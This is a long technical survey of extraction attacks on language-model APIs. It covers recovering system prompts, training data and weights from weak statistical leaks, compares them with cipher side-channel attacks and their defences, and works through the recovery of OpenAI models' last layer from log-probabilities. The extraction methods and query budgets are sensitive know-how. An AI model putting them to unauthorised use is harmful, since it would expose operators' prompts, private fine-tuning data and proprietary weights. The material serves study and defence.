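# Small statistical leaks from deployed AI models, and when they add up to full extraction

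## What a model's interface reveals and how weak signals accumulate

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to their strongest language models without handing over the models. A customer sends text to an application programming interface (API), the company's servers run the model, and the customer gets back an answer. The company keeps everything else private. For about a decade, security researchers have studied how much of it an outsider can reconstruct from the answers. A single answer usually reveals very little. It is harder to say what a million answers reveal, because repeated queries can fully recover some secrets but not others, and the size of the leak per answer only partly explains the difference.

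Operators mostly have four things to protect, and recovery means something different for each.

- The system prompt is text that an operator puts in front of the user's message to set the model's role and rules. Recovering it means getting the wording back, or something close: Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, accepted a reconstruction once it scored 0.80 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order.
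- The training data is the text, trillions of words for the largest models, from which the model learned. Nobody expects to get all of it back, so researchers count recovery passage by passage. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, define extraction as getting the model to output a text from a protected set, either word for word or within a chosen distance of the original.
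- The fine-tuning data is a much smaller set of examples with which a company adapts an existing model to its own purpose. It may contain customer emails or medical notes. Full recovery would return the examples themselves.
- The weights are the billions of numbers that make up the model. Full recovery would give the outsider a working copy. Even a perfect copy can differ from the original in one harmless way: swapping two internal units along with their connections reorders the numbers and leaves every output unchanged, so no outsider can learn the original order.

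### From prompt to text

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model turns the sequence of tokens into one vector, the hidden state, whose length is the model's hidden dimension, or width. Its last step multiplies that vector by a large matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The product is a list of scores called logits, one for every token that could come next.

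The server may then divide all the logits by a number called the temperature. A high temperature makes the resulting probabilities more even, and a low one concentrates them on the likeliest tokens. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so that the results add up to one. In the usual pipeline, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the server next discards the unlikely tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws one token at random. It appends that token to the text and starts again.

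Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and gives them logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%, and the natural logarithms of those, the log-probabilities, are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between the log-probabilities equal the gaps between the logits, so anyone who can see the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary knows the logits up to one constant added to all of them. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses this fact to work back from an API's output to the model's last layer.

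Some APIs also accept a logit bias, a number that the user adds to a chosen token's score before sampling. Developers use it to ban a word or to force a choice between "yes" and "no", but it can also reveal the gap between two logits. In the example, the second token becomes as likely as the first when the user raises its score by exactly 1, so its logit is 1 lower. A user who can bias any token can therefore measure scores that the API never returns.

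An outsider may see only text, or text plus the log-probabilities of the leading tokens, and may or may not be able to adjust token scores. Timing and network packet sizes also leak information, as side channels. Access to log-probabilities makes small leaks much easier to detect. Suppose a secret moves the probability of the answer "yes" from 50% to 51%. A user who can read the log-probability sees it move from −0.693 to −0.673 with one query, while a user who sees only text has to repeat the query many times and count the answers.

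### Which interfaces still show the scores

Two recent papers differ on which token probabilities providers' APIs reveal. Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's Completions and Chat Completions APIs let a user find the log-probability of any token by using the logit bias. A year later, Liu and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude gave no probabilities, while OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud gave them for the top five tokens, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini for the top twenty. Much of the conflict arises because the papers describe different generations of models. Parts of both are now out of date, according to the providers' documentation from late 2026.

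OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat interface, still documents log-probabilities for up to twenty tokens per position and a logit bias between −100 and 100, with a warning that support differs by model. Support is limited on the strongest models. According to *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's guide to the family it released in November 2026, developers must leave out the settings for log-probabilities and custom temperature. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the same restriction for GPT-6 Astra from its release on 3 September. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, however, rules out log-probabilities only when the model reasons before it answers. Developers can switch that reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that these three still return log-probabilities in that mode.

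It is less clear which models support logit bias, because neither of the two guides mentions it. A 2025 version of Microsoft's Azure documentation listed both logit bias and log-probabilities as unsupported on reasoning models. Finlayson and colleagues' description probably fits the older, non-reasoning models, which are being retired. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1.

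Google has closed most of the same channel. It once published a tutorial, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, on printing the log-probability of each token and the alternatives to it. In August 2026 a developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum why the newer models returned no log-probabilities while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply was that this was intended for all 3.x models. Google (2026) announced in its changelog that only existing users can reach the 2.5 models from 18 September. The changelog records no return of the feature through the end of October, by which time Gemini 4 Argon was out. Google Cloud's *GenerationConfig*, which lists request settings, still has fields for log-probabilities, so a listed parameter may not work on every model. It has no field for logit bias. According to a second forum thread,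 *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, Google's newer interface omits log-probabilities altogether. That interface is now the default, according to The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents*.

Users are also losing control over sampling. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), Google's servers ignore custom temperature settings for Gemini 3.6 Flash and later models.

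Liu and colleagues' account is therefore closer to the current situation, though their entry for Gemini now holds only for the 2.5 generation. With the strongest public models from OpenAI and Google, an outsider mostly gets only text and needs many answers to make up for the imprecision of each one.

### Counting many weak answers

Suppose the secret is a single bit, such as whether a hidden prompt contains a certain instruction, and both possibilities are equally likely beforehand. The instruction's only visible effect is to raise the model's rate of answering "yes" to some fixed question from 50% to 51%.

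The attacker asks N times and works out the share of "yes". Chance scatters that share around its true value with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√N. The sensible cutoff lies halfway, at 50.5%, and the attacker goes wrong when chance carries the share more than half a percentage point across it. On a normal curve, 1% of cases lie more than 2.326 standard deviations out on one side. Writing δ for the gap between the two frequencies, an error rate of 1% therefore requires

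δ/2 = 2.326 × 0.5/√N, which gives N = (2.326/δ)².

For δ = 0.01 that comes to about 54,000 queries, and for a move from 50% to 60% about 540. The number of queries is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a signal ten times weaker needs a hundred times as many. The same rule applies when cryptographers recover cipher keys from a chip's power use.

Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the number of queries needed only about fourfold, from 54,000 to about 226,000, because the tails of the normal curve thin out so fast. An attacker with any real signal and enough queries can be nearly sure.

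The calculation assumes that the attacker knows both frequencies in advance, which may be its weakest point in practice. If the attacker has to measure the 50% baseline on a comparable system, the number of queries to the target doubles to about 108,000, and the attacker must send as many again to the stand-in. If the stand-in's baseline is off by half a percentage point, more queries won't correct the error, because averaging removes random scatter but not a constant bias.

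### Bits per answer

Information theory gives a limit that holds for every method, including ones cleverer than counting. The limit uses mutual information, which measures how much, on average, seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an answer Z and a secret T, it is the average of log₂[p(z,t) / (p(z)p(t))], in bits. If the answer is independent of the secret, the fraction is always one and the mutual information is zero. Kaneko and Baldwin use mutual information to measure the leak per query.

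The leak from a yes-or-no answer is simple to compute. A coin that lands heads with probability p has an uncertainty, or entropy, of h(p) bits, which is one bit for a fair coin and less for a biased one. An observer who does not know the secret expects "yes" with probability 50.5%, and h(0.505) is 0.999928. An observer who knows the secret has an uncertainty of either h(0.50), which is 1, or h(0.51), which is 0.999711, for an average of 0.999856. The difference, 0.000072 bits, is the leak per query in the example.

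An attacker who ends up wrong 1% of the time still has h(0.01), or about 0.08 bits, of uncertainty left, so the answers must have supplied the other 0.92 bits. At no more than 0.000072 bits per answer, that takes at least about 13,000 queries, whatever the method. This bound is an application of Fano's inequality. Kaneko and Baldwin publish a similar bound, but as printed it gives 92,000 queries here, more than plain counting needs. Counting takes at most about four times as many queries as the best possible method, so an attacker can reduce the number much further only by finding a question with a stronger signal.

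The same division gives a minimum number of queries for larger secrets. A system prompt of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most about 3,300 bits, which would take some 46 million queries to extract at the leak rate of the example. Ordinary prose is far more predictable than random tokens, so the true figure would be lower. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each holds 1.1 trillion bits. An API that returned twenty log-probabilities of 32 bits at each position would have to produce at least 1.75 billion tokens before its output could contain that much. An API that returned only text would need to produce far more, since text carries at most about 17 bits per token.

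### The running total of evidence

An attacker can close part of the gap between the floor of 13,000 and the count of 54,000 by keeping a running score and stopping early. After every answer, the attacker divides the probability of that answer if the instruction is present by its probability if the instruction is absent, then adds the base-2 logarithm of the ratio to the score. A "yes" contributes log₂(0.51/0.50), or +0.0286, and a "no" contributes log₂(0.49/0.50), or −0.0291. The score is the log-likelihood ratio. Starting from even odds, it equals the logarithm of the current odds, so a total of +6.63 means 99 to 1 in favour of the instruction being present.

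If the instruction is there, the total rises by 0.00029 per answer on average, a hundredth of the size of a single step. After 100 answers the rise is only 0.03, which is hidden by a random scatter of 0.29. Weak signals accumulate because the rise grows in proportion to the number of answers, N, while the scatter grows only in proportion to √N. The two are equal at 10,000 answers, and at 54,000 the rise is 15.6 against a scatter of 6.7.

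An attacker who stops as soon as the total passes +6.63 or −6.63 needs about 22,500 queries on average. This procedure is called the sequential probability ratio test, and Kaneko and Baldwin build the attacker's side of their theory on it. The total is also more practical than a count because it can combine evidence from different questions, weighting each by its strength.

Strong accumulated evidence about a secret may not be enough to recover it. Suppose that training on a passage raises the chance that a model prints it from one in a trillion to one in a billion. That thousandfold increase gives anyone who can read the log-probabilities about ten bits of evidence that the passage was in the training data, but an attacker waiting for the model to print it would need around a billion attempts. Conversely, a model might print a famous text 92% of the time with a given copy in its training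 data and 90% of the time without it. The text is easy to extract, but printing it gives almost no evidence that the copy was in the training data. Liu and colleagues found both patterns when they plotted short email fragments from the Enron archive, which they had used to fine-tune the small model GPT-2. They also proved that, in general, a limit on how well an attacker can tell whether a text was in the training data does not limit extraction.

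### Answers as equations

Some leaks contain no random noise, so an attacker doesn't need to average repeated queries. If a model returns w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for inputs x₁ and x₂ that the user chooses, with w₁ and w₂ secret, then the input (1, 0) returns w₁ and the input (0, 1) returns w₂. Two queries reveal the whole secret whether w₁ is 5 or 0.005, provided the interface prints enough decimals. When a leak is exact, the number of queries needed depends on the number of unknowns, and the square law for weak signals does not apply.

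Real models leak this way when they return log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues start from the last layers of a typical model, which scale the hidden state to a fixed length and then multiply it by the matrix that produces the logits. Vectors of fixed length lie on a sphere, and the matrix stretches and rotates that sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. Every complete set of log-probabilities from the model must correspond to a point on that ellipse. The researchers checked outputs from several open models, including Llama 3.1, against each model's ellipse. The true source was always the closest by several orders of magnitude, and one generation step was enough to identify it.

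Recovering the ellipse takes far more work than checking a point against it. An ellipse in d dimensions has d(d+3)/2 unknowns, which is 2,144 for a width of 64 and about 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse for a model with a million weights and a width of 64, with a small systematic error because a tiny constant in the scaling step pulls the points slightly inside the surface. The time to solve the equations grows as the sixth power of the width, so going from 64 to 4,096 multiplies it by about 69 billion. They judge the method infeasible for production models, so even an exact leak can take too much computation to exploit.

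Another limit on both noisy and exact leaks is that an answer helps the attacker only if it adds to what earlier answers revealed. In the two-weight example, the attacker could have predicted the answer to a third query, so it adds nothing. With noise, the effect is more gradual. The 54,000 answers of the counting attack, at 0.000072 bits each, would add up to 3.9 bits, but the secret contains only one. By the chain rule of mutual information, each answer contributes only what it adds to all the earlier ones, and late in the count most answers confirm what the attacker already believes. If a server returns a stored answer to a repeated question, the second copy adds nothing, so asking 54,000 times is no better than asking once. Similarly, different questions that all depend on one feature of the secret can settle that feature beyond doubt while the attacker learns nothing about the rest.

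## Cipher keys recovered from power use and timing, and the cryptographers' defences

Cryptographers studied accumulating leaks long before language models existed. The secret they were protecting was a cipher key, a random number often 128 or 256 bits long. If the cipher is good, an attacker who sees only its inputs and outputs can do little better than try every key. But the time and power a device uses to run the cipher can depend slightly on the key. The key affects these signals one small piece at a time, so an attacker can recover it piece by piece.

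### A secret exponent, one bit at a time

The American cryptographer Paul Kocher described the first well-known attack of this kind in his 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*. It targets a calculation central to several public-key systems, which raises a number y to a secret power x, divides by n and keeps the remainder. The attacker knows y and n and wants x. A simple program goes through the binary digits of x in order, multiplying the running result by y only if the digit is 1, then squaring the result either way. The time a multiplication takes depends slightly on the numbers involved.

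Suppose the attacker has timed many of these calculations, each with a different y, and already knows the first few digits of x. For every y, the attacker can repeat the calculation up to that point and work out how long the next multiplication would take if the next digit were 1. If the digit is 1, each total includes the time for that multiplication, and subtracting the predicted times reduces the variance of the totals. If the digit is 0, the program never did the multiplication, and the subtraction increases the variance. The attacker chooses whichever digit leaves the smaller variance, then reuses the same timings to find the next digit.

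Kocher tried this on the cryptographic library RSAREF, running on a 120 MHz Pentium. One multiplication took about 1,168 microseconds, with a standard deviation of 12. A whole calculation with a 256-bit exponent took about 420,000 microseconds, with a standard deviation of 235, about twenty times that of a single multiplication. His formula predicted that 250 timings would separate a right guess from a wrong one 84% of the time, and he measured 88.5%. By the same formula, about 1,400 timings would give 99%.

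The attacker can also detect a wrong digit and go back to correct it. After the mistake, the predictions are based on numbers that the program never handled, so no later guess reduces the variance. Kocher's experiment tested the individual choices but did not recover a whole key.

### Differential power analysis

A timing attack gets one number from each operation, while a power measurement can yield thousands, because an oscilloscope records the chip's current throughout the operation. This recording is called a trace. On a badly protected chip, multiplications show up as taller bumps than squarings, so an attacker can read the digits of a secret RSA exponent by eye from a single trace.

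The key's effect on power use is usually far smaller than the noise. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) showed how to extract the key anyway. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) gives a worked example for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher for bulk data. Kocher and colleagues recorded a smart card's power use as it encrypted 4,000 random blocks with AES-128, which has a 16-byte key.

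In its first round, AES-128 combines each byte of the input with one byte of the key using exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 wherever two bits differ, then looks up the result in a public table called the S-box. At the first lookup, the card's power readings averaged 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, with a standard deviation of 10.7. The average was 116.9 when the last bit of the table's output was 1, and 121.9 when it was 0. This difference of 5 is about half a standard deviation, so a single reading is very weak evidence of the bit's value.

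1. Guess the first byte of the key, which has 256 possible values.
2. For each of the 4,000 inputs, calculate the table output that the guess implies and note its last bit.
3. Sort the traces into two piles according to that predicted bit, average each pile and subtract one average from the other.
4. Do the same for all 256 values and keep the one that gives the largest difference.

Under the right guess, the piles match what the chip did and their averages differ by 5. Under a wrong guess, the predicted bits are almost unrelated to the chip's calculation, so each pile is close to a random mixture and the difference is near zero, with a chance scatter of 2 × 10.7/√4,000, or about 0.34. The gap between the right byte and the wrong ones is about 15 standard deviations. By the square law for weak signals, about 450 traces would still give a gap of five. On this card the correct byte was 103,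 and its curve had large spikes while those for 101, 102, 104 and 105 were nearly flat.

The attacker doesn't need to know when the lookup happens, because repeating the subtraction at every point in the trace gives a curve that spikes where the chip was handling the predicted bit.

The same 4,000 traces also reveal the other 15 bytes, because the attacker can sort them differently for each byte. Recovering the whole key takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, while trying every key would take up to 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. In *Prouff & Rivain's Security Proof of Masking, Revisited*, slides for a 2023 talk, Masure gives the general rule that a side channel reduces the work on an N-bit key from 2ᴺ to 2ⁿ × N/n when the attacker can test n bits at a time. A longer key barely helps, since the 32 key bytes of AES-256 take only 8,192 guesses.

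The attack depends on checking one key byte without knowing the others. Early in the first round, the chip holds a value that depends on a single key byte. By the end of that round, the cipher has mixed the bytes together, and the spikes in the smart card's traces disappeared from the second round on. Every bit of the finished ciphertext depends on the whole key, so someone who sees only the ciphertext cannot tell a guess with 15 correct bytes from one with none.

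The 1999 paper had used the older Data Encryption Standard (DES), whose last round takes in 48 of the key's 56 bits, in eight groups of six. Guessing each group separately takes 8 × 64 = 512 guesses, and the attacker can find the other eight bits by trying all 256 combinations. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun published curves, made from 1,000 encryptions, in which the right guess was plainly visible, and *Resistance against Differential Power Analysis* (1999) cites 1,000 as enough to recover the key. A refined version of the attack needed fewer than 15 power traces on most smart cards. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun had by then extracted keys from almost 50 different products.

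Faster hardware can be easier to attack even when each operation leaks less. Kocher and colleagues recovered a complete AES key from a programmable chip in 125 seconds, using one recording of 65,536 encryptions. They write that devices that leak a billionth of a bit or less per operation can be straightforward to break.

### A web server's key over a campus network

A smart card is small and the attacker can hold it, but many people thought an ordinary server was safe from timing attacks because its other work would mask the signal. Brumley and Boneh's *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (2003) tested that belief on OpenSSL, the most widely used open-source encryption library for web servers. The server was about half a mile and three routers away from the attacking computer.

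The server used RSA, whose public key includes a number N that is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who finds q can work out the private key. To speed up decryption, OpenSSL did the calculation separately for p and q, and the time it took changed abruptly when the submitted number passed a multiple of either prime. Brumley and Boneh used this change to find q by binary search, starting from its most significant bit. For each bit, they submitted two numbers, with that bit set to 0 in one and 1 in the other. A noticeable difference in decryption time meant that q lay between the two numbers and the bit was 0, while similar times meant that q lay above both and the bit was 1.

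The difference was only about 0.05% of the decryption time, so they had to repeat the test. For each of the two numbers, they timed 400 neighbouring values seven times, which took 5,600 queries per bit. They needed only the upper 256 bits of the 512-bit prime, because a known algorithm can calculate the rest. The attack took 1,433,600 queries over about two hours, so each query revealed less than 0.0002 bits on average. Fewer than 359,000 queries were enough against a copy of OpenSSL compiled without optimisation. Schindler, Koç and a colleague later made the attack more than ten times as efficient.

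### Constant-time code, noise and blinding

The most direct defence against timing attacks is to make every operation take the same time whatever the key. Programmers avoid branches that depend on secret bits, and they write code that always carries out optional steps and discards the result when it isn't needed. If the code does run in constant time, its timing leaks nothing about the key, however many queries an attacker makes. The chip may still draw different amounts of power for different data, so the guarantee covers only timing.

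Constant-time code is also hard to write and maintain. Kocher listed compiler optimisations, memory caches and variable instruction speeds among the things that bring timing variation back. A compiler may delete a dummy step because nothing uses its result, as Brumley and Boneh pointed out. In one of their tests, adding six instructions that did nothing reversed the sign of the timing difference for one bit, apparently by shifting the rest of the code in memory. A library can therefore pass a timing test and then become vulnerable after an unrelated patch.

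Adding noise is easier, but the number of measurements an attacker needs grows only with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, 1,000 timings break a system whose natural variation is 10 milliseconds. Adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second raises the number to 10 million, which he did not consider an adequate margin, and makes every user wait several seconds on average. To protect against power analysis, designers can also shuffle the order of operations or insert dummy ones, but this is weaker than adding noise, according to Kocher and colleagues. Making the critical moment k times harder to predict raises the number of traces needed only about k-fold, while k times more noise in the readings raises it k²-fold.

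Blinding stops an attacker from predicting how long each step of a decryption should take. The server multiplies the incoming number by a random factor before using the secret exponent, then cancels the factor afterwards. Suppose a toy RSA system has N = 33, a public exponent of 3 and a private exponent of 7. Someone encrypts the message 4 as 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. The server picks the random number 2 and multiplies 31 by 2³ to get 248, which leaves 17. It raises 17 to the 7th power, which leaves 8, and divides by 2 to recover the message, 4. The attacker knows that the server received 31 but not that it raised 17 to the secret exponent, and so cannot calculate the time for any step.

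Even with blinding, an attacker can still see the overall distribution of times, and its average may show how many 1s the exponent contains. Kocher's remedy is to add a random multiple of (p−1)(q−1) to the exponent each time, which changes its digits without changing the answer. He did not call blinding provably secure, since a maliciously designed program could still take times that reveal the key. Blinding did stop Brumley and Boneh's attack on OpenSSL, which failed on version 0.9.7b, where blinding was on by default. They estimated that blinding reduces performance by 2% to 10%.

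### Masking

AES lacks the algebraic structure that makes RSA easy to blind, so designers split its secret values into random pieces called shares. To mask a bit X with two shares, the chip draws a random bit R and stores R and X ⊕ R. Each share alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever X is, so averaging readings of one share over any number of traces reveals nothing about X. The chip runs the entire cipher on shares and combines them only at the end. It can handle linear steps one share at a time, but the nonlinear S-box lookup needs a special procedure in which the shares interact.

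The attacker now has to combine readings of both shares from the same trace. To see what that costs, write every bit as +1 or −1, so that the secret is the product of its shares. Suppose that each reading equals one share plus independent, normally distributed noise with variance σ². The attacker multiplies the readings from each trace and averages the products over all the traces. The noise cancels out in the long run and the average approaches the secret, but the products scatter widely. For n shares their variance is (1 + σ²)ⁿ − 1, which is close to σ²ⁿ when the noise is large. To get the sign right 99% of the time, the attacker needs

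N = 2.326² × [(1 + σ²)ⁿ − 1] traces.

| Shares | Traces needed, noise variance 9 | Traces needed, noise variance 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no masking) | 49 | 541 |
| 2 | 536 | 55,200 |
| 3 | 5,400 | 5.6 million |
| 4 | 54,000 | 563 million |

Each additional share multiplies the attacker's work by about the noise variance. In the construction that most masking schemes build on, the size of the defender's circuit grows only with the square of the number of shares. Going from two shares to four therefore makes the circuit about four times as large, but at a noise variance of 100 it multiplies the attacker's work by about 10,000.

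In this idealised setting, no better way of combining the readings changes the rate of growth. With two shares and a variance of 100, a trace carries about 0.00007 bits about the secret bit, almost the same as one answer in the earlier example of a "yes" rate that moves from 50% to 51%. An attacker therefore again needs at least about 13,000 measurements, and each further share makes the leak roughly 100 times smaller.

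Proofs that cover real ciphers are harder to obtain and give weaker guarantees. According to Prouff and Rivain's *Masking against Side-Channel Attacks* (2013), Chari and colleagues proved in 1999 that the number of observations must grow at least as fast as σⁿ. That is only the square root of the growth in the table. With three shares and a standard deviation of 10, the bound is about 1,000 traces, while the product attack needs 5.6 million. The 1999 proof also covered only the shares themselves, not the calculations that a cipher performs on them. Prouff and Rivain gave the first proof for a complete masked block cipher. It bounds the information that one run leaks about the key and the input, and this bound shrinks exponentially as the number of shares grows.

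These results hold only under certain conditions on the noise. First, there must be enough of it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the attacker reads each share correctly about 98% of the time. The attacker can then read all four shares correctly from a single trace about 91% of the time, so masking gives almost no protection.

The required noise also rises with the number of shares. The chip uses each share many times when it multiplies two masked values, so more shares give the attacker more readings of each one to average. *Noisy Leakage Revisited* (Dziembowski, Faust and Skorski, 2015) measures noise by how far a reading shifts the probabilities of the hidden value, on a scale from 0 (no shift) to 1. It proves that masking is secure for any shift below 1/16 if the attacker sees one reading of each stored share. For full calculations with the standard construction, the permitted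 shift must be inversely proportional to the number of shares, and simple attacks exist where it is not. The proof also removed a requirement that a chip working on bytes be 256 times noisier because a byte has 256 possible values.

The noise on different shares must be independent, and each reading must depend on only one share. Hardware can easily break the second condition. The power a chip draws when it overwrites a stored value often depends on how many bits change. If a program writes X ⊕ R into a register that still holds R, the bits that change are exactly the 1 bits of X. An ordinary one-share attack then works as if the value had never been masked. The chip must also keep refreshing its masks with new random numbers. Prouff and Rivain had to assume that the component that refreshes the masks leaks nothing, and Dziembowski and colleagues needed a similar leak-free component.

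Researchers are still tightening these proofs. *A Decomposition Approach for Evaluating Security of Masking* (2025) gives tight limits on an attacker's success, including in low-noise cases, which earlier work had covered poorly. In *A Formal Security Proof of Masking*, Ueno, Inoue and colleagues (2025) bound the success rate without some of the intermediate models used in earlier proofs. Manufacturers more often hire specialists to attack a product and count the traces the attack needs. Masure explains in *A Decade of Masking Security Proofs* that such a test shows how secure the product is now but must be repeated when attacks improve. A proof stays valid, but it may underestimate the product's security.

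### Keys that change

Masking slows an attacker's recovery of the secret but leaves the secret in place. Designers can also replace the secret before an attacker has gathered enough data to recover it. Kocher noted in 1996 that his timing attack fails if the system uses a new exponent for every operation. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun proposed limiting the number of times a device may use a key and passing the key through a hash function between uses. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that an attacker who knows part of the input learns nothing useful about the output.

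Kocher and colleagues turn this into a limit on how much a device may leak. Suppose a device has a 256-bit key and its designers want the attacker to face at least 192 bits of uncertainty. The device can then leak at most 64 bits about that key in total. If it destroys the key after ten uses, each use may leak up to 6.4 bits. If it uses the same key for 65,536 operations, each may leak only about a thousandth of a bit, and no laboratory can realistically confirm a leak that small.

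Hashing the key after every transaction gives a much looser limit on leakage. Three steps leak information about each key (its derivation, its use, and the derivation of its successor), so each step may leak up to 64/3, or about 21, bits. This limit stays the same however many transactions the device performs, because what an attacker learns about one key does not combine with what leaks about the next.

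As a payment card's key changes, the bank has to compute the same key. If the card has hashed its key a million times, a key tree saves the bank from repeating all million steps. The card and the bank share a root key, and two different hash-like functions derive a left and a right child key from any key. Twenty levels below the root there are about a million keys, and the bank can reach any of them in 20 steps. Counters limit how often the card uses each key in the tree. The EMV standard for payment cards uses this approach.

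Leakage-resilient cryptography tries to prove that a scheme stays secure under any leak up to a given size. In the model that Dziembowski and Pietrzak introduced in 2008, as Prouff and Rivain describe it, the attacker chooses what to learn about the memory that each step processes, but receives only a limited number of bits per step. The total leak has no limit because the system runs indefinitely. A fixed key would therefore be insecure, since an attacker who learned one bit per step could recover a 256-bit key in 256 steps. Dziembowski and Pietrzak built a generator that replaces part of its secret state at each step, which lets it produce an unlimited stream of secure, random-looking output.

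The proof relies heavily on the restriction that each step can leak only from the memory it is processing. If the attacker could ask about the whole state, and each new state followed from the previous one by a fixed rule, changing the secret would not help. The attacker could have the first step reveal one bit of the key that the system will use at step 1,000, the second step another bit of that same key, and so on, and would have the whole key by the time the system reached step 1,000.

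Researchers dispute how well the model fits actual chips. Dziembowski and colleagues note that a power trace may take up megabytes or even gigabytes, so a leak of a few bits per step describes it poorly. Prouff and Rivain make the same criticism and consider the proposed constructions unsuited to small devices such as smart cards. Their own model allows readings of any length and limits only how much each one reveals about the value being processed. The re-keying used in payment cards avoids some of this difficulty because it requires only an estimate of the leak per transaction. However, it also requires a secret that the owner can replace at will, such as a random key, and a trained model's weights cannot be replaced that way.

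## The last layer of OpenAI's models recovered from log-probabilities

An operator usually serves the same weights for months, so an outsider can combine all the answers collected in that time. In March 2024 two research groups independently showed how to use this against commercial language models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last weight matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to an unknown linear transformation, for less than $20 in total. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found almost the same method and applied it to gpt-3.5-turbo, then a popular OpenAI chat model. The leak is exact, so the attacker needs only enough answers to solve for the unknowns.

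### Counting independent answers

The last matrix, which turns the hidden state into scores, has one column per hidden dimension. For example, a toy model with four tokens and two hidden dimensions might have the hidden states (1, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1) for three prompts.

| Token | Secret weights | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
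| B | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1, 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| D | −2, −3 | −2 | −5 | −9 |

For prompt 3, token C scores 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. Each answer is a list of four scores, but the two numbers in the hidden state determine all four. The lists this model can produce therefore all lie on a plane in the four-dimensional space of possible lists.

Suppose an attacker has the full answers to prompts 1 and 2 but sees only the scores of A and B for prompt 3, which are 3 and 1. The only combination of the first two answers that fits is twice the first plus the second, so C must score 5 and D must score −9. The scores of A and B determine the rest of every later answer in the same way. To find the hidden dimension, the attacker collects answers until new ones are combinations of the old ones, then counts how many were independent.

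If the API returns log-probabilities, each list differs from the model's scores by an unknown constant. Subtracting the list's average from every entry removes that constant. The adjusted lists still lie in a space whose dimension is at most the model's hidden dimension.

Rounding pushes every real answer slightly off the plane, which complicates the count. Both groups therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds the perpendicular directions in which a set of lists varies and measures the variation along each. For the toy model, it would give two sizeable values, and any others would be close to zero. Carlini and colleagues took the width to be the number of values before the steepest drop.

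They first tried this on six open models with published widths. For Pythia-1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, the number of sizeable values rose with every query until it reached 2,048, then stayed there. The count was within one of the true width for five of the six models, including Meta's LLaMA 65B, which has a width of 8,192. Storing the weights of LLaMA 7B at 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 changed neither the result nor the number of queries needed.

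GPT-2 Small was the exception. It has a width of 768, but the method gave 757. At the model's usual numerical precision, its hidden states vary in only 757 directions, and the other 11 appear only at higher precision. The attack measures the width a model uses, which can be slightly less than its designed width.

### From the count to the matrix

The same answers also yield the matrix. If the attacker writes the toy model's first two answers side by side, the rows for A, B, C and D are (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 3) and (−2, −5). These rows differ from the secret weights but can produce exactly the same scores. For example, Prompt 3 had the hidden state (3, 1) under the true weights. Under the recovered ones, the hidden state (2, 1) gives C a score of 1×2 + 3×1 = 5 and D a score of −2×2 − 5×1 = −9, as before.

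The recovered matrix equals the true one multiplied by an unknown square matrix, which depends on the hidden states behind the chosen answers. Carlini and colleagues prove that no set of queries can completely remove this ambiguity, because a second model could have a different last matrix, reverse the change in its earlier layers, and answer every query identically.

The square matrix has width × width entries, or about 67 million for LLaMA 65B. The last layer has 8,192 × 32,000, or about 262 million, weights, so about a quarter of its numbers stay undetermined. To measure accuracy on the open models, the researchers used the true weights to find the best-fitting transformation, applied it to the recovered matrix, and compared the result with the true weights. The typical remaining error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, against about 0.02 for a matrix of random starting weights.

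An attacker can use the recovered matrix without resolving the ambiguity, because it lets them calculate the model's full list of scores from a small part of that list. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this reduces the number of API calls needed for a full list from 20,000 to about 800. Reconstructing hidden prompts from a model's scores, which a later section covers, therefore also takes fewer calls.

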